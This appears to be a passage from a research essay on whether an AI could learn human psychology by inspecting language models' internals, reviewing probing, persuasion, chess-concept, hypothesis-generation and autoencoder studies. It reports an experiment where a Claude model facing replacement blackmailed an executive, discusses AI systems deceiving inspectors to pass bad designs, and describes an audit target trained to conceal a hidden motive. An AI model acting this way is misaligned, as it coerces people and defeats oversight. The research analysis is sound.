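Suppose a hypothetical probe scores 0.80 and the ceiling is 0.90. If simple word counts score 0.40, the probe closes 80% of the gap between word counts and the ceiling. If word counts score 0.78, it closes only 17% of the gap, and the same 0.80 is poor evidence that the model inferred anything.

Garg applied this check to four well-known probing studies, including one on user demographics. Some of their claims held up, but the input text alone largely explained others. A probe's accuracy therefore can't by itself establish that a model represents its user, though the model might still do so.

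The evidence on emotions is somewhat better. The Tylenol test largely avoids this problem because its wording hardly changes. Sofroniew and colleagues also found one set of directions for the emotions of whoever is speaking in a dialogue and another, almost at right angles to the first, for the other party's emotions. The same directions appeared when they replaced the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model seems to track a user's emotions with the same representations it uses for any character in a dialogue.

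The researchers had less success with feelings that a speaker keeps hidden. A probe trained on several kinds of dialogue picked the hidden emotion from fifteen options with 76% accuracy, compared with 7% by chance. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. The researchers suspect the probe had learned quirks of its training dialogues.

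### Predicting what people believe and choose

Someone who reads the label on a closed bag of popcorn marked "chocolate" will think it contains chocolate. Psychologists use stories like this to test theory of mind, and language models often complete them correctly. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, tried to find the weights responsible. For each weight *θ*ᵢ, they estimated how much small changes to it would harm the model's answers to such questions, using the average over examples of

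(∂*loss* / ∂*θ*ᵢ)².

Researchers picked the most sensitive weights, left out those that also mattered for ordinary text, and replaced the rest with the average of the other weights in the same matrix. Changing as little as 0.001% of a model's weights lowered its scores. Llama 3 8B's average score fell from 61.7% to 49.0%, and its score on questions about what a person misled by a label would believe fell from 66% to 32%. Random changes had no such effect.

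Further experiments by Wu and colleagues showed that these weights are closely tied to the mechanism that tracks each token's position in the text. Changing them also made the models worse at repeating a passage word for word and lowered most of the models' scores on a broad test of knowledge. In Jamba, which handles position differently, the researchers found no set of weights that caused comparable damage when changed. These results suggest that the weights are not where the model keeps its understanding of other minds.

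The size of the effect should also be treated with some caution, because the researchers tried many settings for each model and reported whichever one harmed theory of mind most. Even with that selection, the chat-tuned version of Llama 3 8B improved from 87.5% to 96% on the mislabelled-container questions, though its average over all the tasks fell. An interpreter that understood these weights perfectly would mainly learn how a model keeps track of where it is in a story, which is necessary for following what each character knows but isn't knowledge of people.

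The most impressive results on prediction come from Centaur, a language model trained further on records of psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024, *Centaur*) presented it as a foundation model of human cognition and published the work in *Nature* the following year. The data covered more than 10 million trials from about 60,000 participants in 160 tasks (Pirolli, 2025, *Not Even Wrong*). Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than every model psychologists had built for a single task.

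Pirolli nevertheless argues that Centaur leads away from a unified theory of cognition and towards a unified model of behaviour with no cognition in it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a related objection, that a system that thinks and one that doesn't would score the same on a test based only on output. Like Guest's comparison with a calculator, both are objections to Centaur as an account of the mind, not to its predictions.

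Centaur has a different weakness as evidence for the contents premise. It learned from millions of recorded human choices as well as ordinary text, so its accuracy doesn't show how well a language model can predict people from text alone. The comparison with psychologists' models also tests only behaviour. It shows that the finished network can predict people, but not which weights it uses to do so or whether an interpreter could extract the knowledge.

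### Persuasion

The behavioural evidence for influence is much stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy stance from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems moved participants' ratings 8.2 points further than randomly chosen laypeople did. They also beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters included four world champions, had chosen the topics, and had spent about eight hours preparing.

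In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional canvassers each tried to get participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

The effects on attitudes faded. Among participants who returned five to ten months later, the AI's effect dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

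Hackenburg and colleagues attributed the AI systems' persuasive advantage over human debaters to longer, faster replies rather than a better understanding of people. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received coaching. Across the human and AI conditions, the average number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variance in persuasive effect, while the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

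An AI could know many claims about public policy, and write quickly, without understanding psychology well. One explanation the researchers consider is that a longer list of claims is more likely to include the argument a given person is most receptive to. If so, an AI that can try many arguments has less need to know in advance which will work. The researchers also told the AI what strategy to use, based on earlier experiments, so its success doesn't show that it would have found the strategy itself. Knowledge about people may still have contributed. The canvassing experiment is weak evidence that it did, since participants rated the AI above the canvassers on empathy as well as on argument.

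Researchers know much less about where in the weights this skill is located. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) come closest to answering this in *How Do LLMs Persuade?* They trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.2 3B to detect whether a persuasion attempt succeeds, the listener's personality, and whether the speaker appeals to logic, emotion or credibility. They used about 100 synthetic dialogues for each category. The probes could often find the point where someone gave in or refused, but in one conversation the estimated chance of success wrongly rose when a person who had refused to donate said "Have a nice day!"

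However, Llama 3.2 3B was reading dialogues that people or other models had produced, not persuading anyone itself. The probes therefore locate information for recognising persuasion, which a person may have without being persuasive. Jaipersaud and colleagues used the probes to read activations but didn't steer the model with them, so it is unclear whether the same directions would help it persuade anyone.

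One experiment in the emotion study comes closer to locating the representations involved in influencing people. Sofroniew and colleagues placed an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company, where it learned from emails that it would soon be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering it with the "desperate" vector raised the rate and steering it with the "calm" vector lowered it, so the vectors affected whether the model put pressure on a person. The experiment didn't test whether the pressure would have worked, or locate the model's knowledge that people fear exposure.

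### How well the labels fit

Much of this evidence depends on labels such as "surprised" and "consultant", and a feature is often vaguer than its label. In one example from the emotion study, a user asks the model to review an attached contract but attaches nothing, and the "surprised" vector becomes highly active as the model detects the omission. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the vector may respond broadly to violated assumptions. A violated assumption is a much less human idea than surprise, and an AI trained only on mathematics could already have it. Lu and colleagues were also unsure what to call some of their dimensions. The third dimension differed from model to model, and they put a question mark after every name they gave it.

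*Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026) gave seven language models 9,870 texts whose writers had reported their own emotions, and asked which of six emotions each text implied. The researchers then switched off sparse-autoencoder features to see which ones affected the answers. Fear depended on a few strong features. Disgust depended on many weak ones, which tended to be active together with the features for anger (average correlation 0.48). In some models, disgust also split into two parts, one for contamination and bodily aversion and another for breaches of social norms.

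Switching off an emotion's features in the last layers of Gemma 2 9B could still change around 80% of the answers that the model had originally got right. But an interpreter that took a "disgust" feature's label at face value would misunderstand the feature. Shu and colleagues note that human annotators also often find disgust and anger in the same text, so the blurring is not necessarily an error in the model. A feature that mixes the two emotions may describe people better than a label that names only one.

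What a language model has learned about people may be false, even if it is labeled perfectly. If liars in novels usually avoid eye contact, a model will learn this pattern because it helps predict the text, whether or not real liars do the same. A model can therefore produce human-like writing using a mistaken psychology, if the people who wrote its training text shared the mistake. An interpreter that learned its psychology from such a model might be bad at manipulating real people.

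Chat models have another source of information about people. After pretraining, many developers have people judge a model's answers, then train the model to produce answers that would score well. These judgements are direct evidence of what people approve of, including what they approve of for bad reasons. To the extent that this training leaves traces in the weights, an interpreter studying a chat model could learn how real judges respond. A system would need that knowledge to get a bad design past its inspectors.

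## Cases in which people learned a subject from a network's internals

A language model can contain a great deal about people that no one is able to extract. In a few cases, though, people have learned about a subject by examining a network trained on it, which strengthens the uptake premise. Most of these cases concerned subjects other than human behaviour, but they give some idea of what this kind of learning requires.

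### Recovering a whole method of addition

The most complete recovery concerns arithmetic. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero on reaching a limit *p*, as hours do on a clock. The networks treat a number *a* as an angle *wa*, where *w* is a whole-number multiple of 2π/*p*, and represent it by its cosine and sine. They combine two numbers using identities such as

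cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*),

which turn addition into rotation about a circle. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by examining the weights and activations and by removing parts of the computation.

Nanda and colleagues already understood addition and trigonometry, but they learned that a network had combined the two. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. Nanda and colleagues found this method of addition while trying to explain grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones.

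The result does not hold for every network trained on this task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes later work in which different training settings produced different mechanisms for it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) was still investigating exactly how a trained network uses these angles.

An interpreter that had never heard of addition might have understood the network nearly as well. It could have arranged the unlabelled tokens around a circle and noticed that the network adds their positions, which is almost all there is to modular addition. To understand flattery from a network's internals, it would also need to know what the tokens refer to.

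### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in the journal *PNAS* in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its network for ideas that the best human players lacked.

They represented a concept as a direction *v* in AlphaZero's activations. For a given position, they recorded the activations *z*⁺ along the line of play its search selected and *z*⁻ along a worse one. They then looked for a direction with few non-zero entries that satisfied *v*·*z*⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ at each step, so that the concept was at least as strong in the better line as in the worse one.

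To find which directions represented teachable concepts, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet know a concept and trained it on positions that illustrated it. They then checked whether it chose the same moves as the full version in new positions of the same kind. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. A further test kept only those that AlphaZero's games could account for better than human games could.

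Four grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts that remained. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player chose moves in a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for them, and then was tested on new positions that illustrated the same concepts. The players' scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%.

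Each player saw only about a dozen positions in each phase, so the smallest gain amounts to about one more correct answer. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, and all four players received the training. The scores therefore don't show whether the players learned a concept or got used to the kinds of moves AlphaZero plays.

The grandmasters, who knew chess about as well as anyone alive, learned from positions and moves, with no description of the concept in words. Deleting the labels from an interpreter's notes might therefore not prevent a leak, at least if the interpreter already knew the domain well.

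Schut and colleagues set out to find new knowledge "without a priori knowing what it is or where to start", according to the paper's significance statement, quoted by Bownds (2025) in *An example of AI representing concepts*. In the abstract of the *PNAS* version (2025), they compare the search to looking for a needle in a haystack.

Existing concepts may be least helpful in the parts of a network that matter most. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers.

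### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease

The company Prima Mente trained a 7-billion-weight network called Pleiades on human DNA, including fragments that circulate in the blood, and used it to detect Alzheimer's disease. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, investigated what the detector relied on.

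The researchers expected the detector to rely on methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that earlier research had linked to the disease. Probes showed that Pleiades encoded both methylation and the length of each DNA fragment. They then trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the detector's performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length.

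To check the finding, Goodfire built a much simpler classifier without Pleiades. Goodfire started with 2,478 measurements of fragment length in different regions of the genome and kept the 11 that were most consistently informative among 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis. On 25 people from another study, the classifier had an AUC of 0.78. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, and guessing would give 0.5. A similar classifier based on methylation scored 0.55. With so few people, the 95% ranges overlap (0.56 to 0.95 for length and 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation).

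On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model, which is a strong claim for a test on 25 people. In its longer account, the company acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected, and that only laboratory work could establish a biological cause.

The researchers were looking for a medical hypothesis, and only its content surprised them. They also knew that shortened DNA fragments had been linked to other diseases and that certain lengths correspond to how DNA wraps around proteins. An interpreter that knew no biology could have recognised fragment length, which only requires counting, but it would have needed the doctors' diagnoses to connect length with Alzheimer's.

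### What makes readers click a headline

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) uses a network's representations to learn about human behaviour. Its method, HypotheSAEs, searches for properties of a text that predict how people respond to it or something about who wrote it.

One of their datasets came from Upworthy, a website known for attention-grabbing headlines. Upworthy had shown visitors different headlines for the same article at random and counted the clicks. For each article, Movva and colleagues paired the headline with the highest click rate and the one with the lowest. They used about 8,800 pairs for training and kept 4,400 for the final test. The method has three steps:

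1. A network from OpenAI converts each headline into 1,536 numbers, called an embedding. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the embeddings split them into 288 features.
2. A regression predicts which headline in a pair got more clicks from the differences in their feature strengths. It minimises the prediction error plus *λ*(|*β*₁| + |*β*₂| + …), where each *β* is the weight given to one feature. The penalty sets most of these weights to exactly zero, and the researchers adjust *λ* until 20 features remain.
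3. A language model, GPT-4o, reads ten headlines that activate a feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and describes what distinguishes them. It makes three attempts. A smaller model checks each description on 200 more examples, and the researchers keep the one that fits best.

Each description is a hypothesis, such as that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks. For the test, the smaller model marked which of the unused headlines fitted each description. Fifteen of the 20 hypotheses were statistically significant under a strict threshold in a regression that included them all. Headlines got more clicks if they mentioned surprise or shock, or described something embarrassing. They got fewer if they asked the reader a question or reported something good for a community. The best of three rival methods produced five significant hypotheses.

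The 20 descriptions together had an AUC of 0.69, so they predicted clicks moderately well. Five hypotheses from an earlier study of the same headlines scored 0.59, and adding the 15 significant descriptions raised this to 0.70. Upworthy assigned headlines at random, so the headlines caused the differences in clicks. However, a headline that mentions shock also differs from its rival in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of mentioning shock.

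These findings came from embeddings, which are a network's output, and Movva and colleagues did not try to explain how the network computes them. The case therefore supports the claim that an interpreter can learn about people from a network's representations, but it provides less evidence about reverse-engineering.

#### What the labels contributed

Movva and colleagues also worked out how much predictive value a label can lose. Let *S*(*Z*) be the difference in average outcome between texts that activate a feature and texts that don't, and *S*(*Ẑ*) the same difference for texts that do and don't fit the feature's label. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, then

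|*S*(*Ẑ*) − *S*(*Z*)| ≤ *δ*,

where *δ* is small if the label and the feature nearly always coincide. A label that fits a predictive feature closely enough must therefore be predictive too.

This guarantee is loose in practice. For restaurant reviews, another of their datasets, the researchers generated ten labels for each of 20 features, and the best label typically scored 0.79 out of 1 for fit. If labels fitted the headline features equally well, *δ* would be at least 0.21, larger than all but one of the effects on clicks. The test on unused headlines is much better evidence that the labels work.

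A poor label for a feature can lose nearly all the predictive power of a good one. For one feature of the restaurant reviews, a label about disputes over bills and refunds explained 10% of the variation in ratings, while a worse label, about managers trying to deal with a complaint, explained 0.3%. An interpreter could therefore have found a feature that predicts ratings well, misunderstood it, and learned almost nothing it could apply elsewhere.

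But an interpreter that knew nothing about humans could use the predictor without any labels. It could run the first two steps, which don't require knowing what surprise or even a headline is, and finish with 20 unnamed features that predict clicks. The labels helped people understand the predictor, but replacing the features with them reduced predictive accuracy on the restaurant reviews and left it unchanged on another dataset, of speeches in Congress.

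The interpreter needed the click counts, which record what people did. A developer trying to keep an AI ignorant of people would withhold them. The replies that a language model predicts might partly substitute for them.

Researchers can use records of what people approve of instead of clicks. In *Position* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues describe a study that used sparse autoencoders to find which features of a chatbot's answers predict people's judgements of them. The study found some unsafe preferences, including that people often preferred toxic answers to the alternatives.

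### What the interpreters brought with them

In all these cases, the interpreter already knew the subject. HypotheSAEs needed no expert on headlines, but GPT-4o wrote the labels and had learned about surprise and embarrassment from human text. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) later added more prior knowledge by modifying the second step so that researchers can account for other variables they believe to be relevant.

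Sharkey and colleagues list several more cases. In one, researchers used a network trained on photographs of defendants and the decisions of judges to study how faces affect judgements. Sharkey and colleagues say that most scientists cannot yet learn from networks in this way, because recognising a significant new pattern takes expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the subject itself.

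The interpreters also discarded most of what they found. Movva and colleagues kept 20 of their 288 features, and Schut and colleagues rejected nearly all their candidate concepts. The chess study took a great deal of work, but extraction can be quick. HypotheSAEs processed the speeches in Congress in 18 minutes for $1.29. It was this cheap because Movva and colleagues had outcome records to guide the selection and a language model that could already name the selected features.

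An interpreter with those two resources may hardly need the network's internals. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) presents ExperiGen, a system of AI agents that propose and test hypotheses. It found more valid hypotheses than the methods it was compared with, including HypotheSAEs, on datasets of every size tested.

### Learning about people without looking for it

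In the main cases, all the interpreters except Nanda and colleagues wanted to learn about the subject, even if they did not know what they would find. The developers of an AI ignorant of humans would instead ask it how a language model works, and it might have no more reason to study what the model knows about people than what it knows about other subjects.

One reply is that explaining a language model means labelling all its features, many of which concern people, so an interpreter working through the list would eventually reach a feature for flattery. Such lists exist before anyone has a question about people. For example, *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder already trained on an outside collection of text as a set of concepts for social science.

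The usual way of grading labels also supports this reply. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical procedure, in which a language model writes a description of a feature from sample texts, then uses only that description to predict where the feature will be active in other texts. The better the predictions match the real activations, the higher the score. A list of tokens would score well for a feature that responds to particular words but badly for one that responds to flattery in any wording. An interpreter graded this way would therefore have a reason to work out what flattering passages have in common.

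But a complete list of labels would contain less knowledge of people than it might seem. Movva and colleagues had the feature for surprise among their 288 before they used any click counts. They learned from the counts that surprise attracts readers and that questions put them off. Without the counts, they would have learned only that the network distinguishes headlines about surprise from other headlines. Similarly, an interpreter can't learn what frightened people do from the label "afraid" on an emotion vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

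A full explanation of a language model would also cover how its features affect one another, such as how a feature for compliments leads to one for thanks, so the interpreter would learn something about people even if that was not its aim. Nanda and colleagues learned a method of addition in this way, because they could not have explained the network without it. Nobody has explained a large language model this completely. The chess study also suggests that an interpreter could fail to learn much of what a model encodes, since an earlier version of AlphaZero failed to learn most of the concepts even though it had the same design and already played chess.

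An interpreter trying to catch deception might also be looking for knowledge of people, as deliberately as Movva and colleagues were when they studied headlines. It has to find the features a model uses when it misleads someone. To recognise those features in unfamiliar cases, it would need some idea of what that person believes and what would change that belief.

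## Whether meaning can be decoded without prior knowledge of people

The interpreters that learned about chess, medicine and headlines from a network already had the concepts they needed to recognise what they found. An AI without human concepts would have to work out what a feature refers to from its structure and function alone. Linguists and philosophers have debated a similar problem about language models, which learn from text without encountering the things it describes.

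### The octopus test

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns. In time it learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

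The octopus can probably keep up small talk, which needs only to be coherent. Its ignorance matters more when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to, so it couldn't build the device, but it may get by with "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said this in reply to similar messages. Finally, when an angry bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no idea what she means.

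Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent that a speaker can use *e* to convey, usually about something outside language. The octopus observes only the expressions. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives. They compare such a system to someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a Chinese dictionary.

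If Bender and Koller are right, an interpreter could record every relation between a language model's tokens and never discover that some of them concern flattery. Their story is less reassuring about deception, because the octopus successfully impersonates B as long as A only wants to chat. They explain that A assumes the messages come from someone with intentions and reads meaning into them. The octopus struggles when A needs help with physical objects, but a system trying only to win an inspector's approval might never have to give that kind of help.

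### Can relations between words supply their meaning?

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that meaning depends mostly on how concepts relate to one another, a view philosophers call conceptual role theory. They point out that a postage stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or exist only as an online record, because people call something a stamp if they pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, and they accept that the octopus lacks some parts, such as knowing what a coconut looks like.

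A remark counts as flattery because of the speaker's motives and the response the speaker hopes to get, not because of any characteristic appearance. The concepts that developers most want to withhold may therefore be ones that an interpreter can learn unusually well from their relations to other concepts. But those other concepts, such as vanity and favours, are also human ones. An interpreter could know all these relations and still not realise that they apply to the inspectors reading its designs.

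Piantadosi and Hill also argue that text can reveal the thinking that produced it, much as measurements of the moon's movement can reveal gravity. They cite a mathematical result showing that an observer can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a complicated moving system from a record of one changing quantity. The observer could not tell from that geometry alone whether the system was a pendulum or a heart.

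Their example of AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, has the same limitation. AlphaFold never received a zinc ion as input, yet it often arranges a protein correctly around the place where one belongs. The network has learned something useful about zinc, but people who already knew chemistry recognised that the gap was for a zinc ion. An interpreter might likewise infer from a language model's predictions that some unseen kind of thing produced its text, and learn to predict that thing, without connecting it to the people around the interpreter.

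A bolder reply accepts that words need reference but holds that a learner can find it without labelled examples. If the pattern of similarities between "red", "orange" and "turquoise" in text resembles the pattern of similarities between the colours themselves, a learner with a camera could match the two patterns and discover which word goes with which colour. Piantadosi and Hill cite some evidence for this resemblance from Abdou and colleagues, who found that a model trained only on text recovered key parts of the geometry of colour. The reply depends on whether a learner can match the two patterns by their structure alone.

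### How much an interpreter resembles the octopus

An interpreter that reads weights has some advantages over the octopus. Training has already condensed the patterns in an enormous amount of text, so the interpreter doesn't have to find them all itself. It can also experiment by changing one word in a message and seeing how the model's predicted reply changes, and it can repeat this thousands of times, whereas the octopus can only listen until it cuts the cable.

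Bender and Koller define the meaning of a computer program as the function from its inputs to its outputs, and argue that a model trained only on the text of programs, without seeing any of them run, could not learn it. By their definition, an interpreter that can run a language model can learn what the network means as a program. But its experiments reveal only which words people are likely to write next, so it is still in the octopus's position with respect to the words the network processes.

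Bender and Koller allow that a system might learn meaning from text combined with something else, such as photographs or records of whether a conversation succeeded. Developers could accidentally supply such conversation records. If operators accept some of an interpreter's reports and send others back, their responses record which words had which effect on people.

### Matching two languages without a dictionary

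Experiments on translation provide the best evidence that a learner can match patterns by shape. Lample and colleagues showed in 2017 that a system can learn to translate between two languages from separate collections of text, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller concede that if such systems became as accurate as those trained on translated examples, this would seem either to contradict their conclusion or to show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

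An early way to match the words of two languages works roughly as follows:

1. A network learns a vector, or list of numbers, for every word in English, using only English text. Another does the same for French. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors.
2. An algorithm looks for a rotation *W* that lays the cloud of English vectors over the French cloud. It can do this by training another network to tell rotated English vectors from French ones, and adjusting *W* until that network can no longer do so.
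3. The algorithm picks out pairs of words, *x*ᵢ in English and *y*ᵢ in French, that are now each other's nearest neighbours. It treats these pairs as a provisional dictionary and finds the rotation that minimises the sum of |*Wx*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ|².
4. It uses the improved rotation to find better pairs, and repeats the process.

The third step has an exact solution. The best *W* is *UV*ᵀ, where *USV*ᵀ is the singular value decomposition of the sum of *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢᵀ. This decomposition splits a matrix into two rotations and a stretch.

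The algorithm doesn't need information about what words refer to. It relies on similar irregularities in the two clouds. Grindrod mentions one example: "king" − "man" + "woman" is close to "queen". The same difference separates "uncle" from "aunt". If French has matching pairs, they help to determine the rotation. A perfectly regular cloud would be useless, because points spaced evenly around a circle fit over one another in many positions.

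Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, used a similar idea to translate between networks that turn whole passages into vectors. Their method, vec2vec, gives each network an adapter, *A*₁ or *A*₂, and passes the result through a shared translator *T*. If the two networks represent the same passage as *u* and *v*, then after training

*T*(*A*₁(*u*)) ≈ *T*(*A*₂(*v*)),

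even though *u* and *v* may be far apart and training never reveals which vectors belong together.

Jha and colleagues tested the method on passages from a question-answering dataset, in batches of 8,192. When vec2vec translated vectors into the space of a network called GTR, the nearest vector belonged to the right passage 99% of the time. The right passage had an average rank of 1.19, compared with about 4,096 for random guessing. The average cosine similarity between a translated vector and the correct one was 0.80, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

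A rival method, which pairs the two clouds of vectors to minimize the total mismatch, achieved a cosine similarity of 0.70 but almost never ranked the right passage first, placing it at 2,774 on average. Vectors can therefore point in roughly the right direction without identifying the right passage. An interpreter's map of a language model could likewise fit well overall even if nearly every label was wrong.

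Jha and colleagues obtained these figures on the same dataset they used for training, so they don't show how well the translator would work on unfamiliar kinds of text. A more serious problem with applying the figures to a human-ignorant AI is that both networks in each pair had learned from human writing. Each already had its own representation of flattery, and vec2vec only had to match the two. A human-ignorant AI has no representation of flattery to match. An algorithm that minimises distance would still return something, perhaps a feature for amplifying a signal, and the interpreter might not notice the mistake.

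### Mathematics and physics as a foothold

A scientific AI and a language model would have some subjects in common, such as numbers, distances and chemical reactions, because people write about these too. The interpreter could look for features in the language model that behave like numbers, match them to its own, and use those matches to identify other features. Once it had identified "three", for example, it could find the words for things that people count.

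Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick's work on directions and colours suggests that a few such matches might be enough to work out many others. As Piantadosi and Hill describe it, language models given a few examples connecting words with the world could align the rest of their structure with it, which suggests that they already had the right relations. A model that knows how the words for directions relate to one another might need to learn only which way is "left" and which is "up".

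Directions and colours are small domains, however, and a few examples can fix the position of everything in them. Word vectors can have thousands of dimensions. Suppose, for illustration, that a language model's vectors have 4,000 dimensions and that the words for mathematics and physics vary along only 500 of them. Matching those words would fix the rotation in the 500 dimensions, but the interpreter could still rotate the other 3,500 in any way without affecting the matches. If most knowledge of people lies in those other dimensions, knowing mathematics and physics would do little to help the interpreter find it.

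Patel and Pavlick's result may be more worrying when applied to examples of human behaviour. Their language models had learned how concepts relate to each other but not what they refer to, and an interpreter that has thoroughly mapped a language model is in the same position. A few records of what real people did, matched to the right features, might then teach it more than thousands of matches between features and physics.

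An interpreter might also build a concept of people from ideas it already has. An AI that had studied game theory as a branch of mathematics would know about senders, receivers, payoffs and false beliefs in the abstract. It might notice that dialogues seem to come from sources with limited information and conflicting goals. It could then describe flattery as a message that makes the receiver more likely to grant a request without improving the request. This description leaves out most of what a person knows about flattery, but it would be enough to cause trouble in the transit audit.

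The translation experiments don't test this kind of inference, so it is hard to say how likely it is. But the possibility suggests that what the developers count as science matters, because an AI trained on economics and evolutionary biology would have much more to build on than one trained on topology.

### How automated interpreters get their labels

Today's interpreters avoid the problem because they already know what words refer to. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice of having a language model label features from sample texts to a 2023 method by Bills and colleagues for single neurons. That method also graded each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activations.

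Meng and colleagues removed the sample texts. They inserted a feature's direction into the activations of Google's Gemma 3 and trained the model to write the feature's label. They trained three sizes of the model on 12,000 examples each, using features from about a quarter of the way through each network. The 1-billion-weight model's labels agreed with the existing ones for 20% of new features, the 4-billion model's for 33%, and the 27-billion model's for 48%. Quadrupling the number of examples raised the largest model's score only to 52%.

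These results are consistent with the models relying mainly on prior knowledge, and with the larger ones having more of it. But each model had its own sparse autoencoder, so differences between the autoencoders may have affected the comparison. The existing labels may also be wrong, because language models wrote them from sample texts.

#### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method that produces explanations without any labelled features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two networks. A verbalizer receives a list of activations *h* and writes a short text *z*. A reconstructor receives only that text and tries to recover the activations. Training minimises the average of

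|*h* − *R*(*z*)|²,

where *R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's output. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activations and 1 if it recovers them perfectly.

Nothing in this objective requires the text to be true, or even to be English. The networks write and read English because of how the researchers prepare them:

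- Both networks start as copies of the language model under study, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced *h*.
- Simple copies made training unstable, and the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never received activations from a later layer as input. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one.
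- They trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to recover the activations from the summaries. After this warm start, the fraction of variance explained was typically 0.3 to 0.4.
- Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for texts from which the reconstructor could recover the activations, while the reconstructor continued to learn. A penalty on changes in the verbalizer's output helped to keep it readable. The fraction rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

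The explanations sometimes include what a model has inferred about a user from context, such as gender or occupation. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The explanations referred to Russian well before the reply began, and suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

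Explanations also often contain invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a passage's general theme were more reliable than specific claims, and that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring tokens.

#### What the audit shows about learning from internals

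Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the method could help an AI auditor discover a model's hidden motive. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed preferences of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal this.

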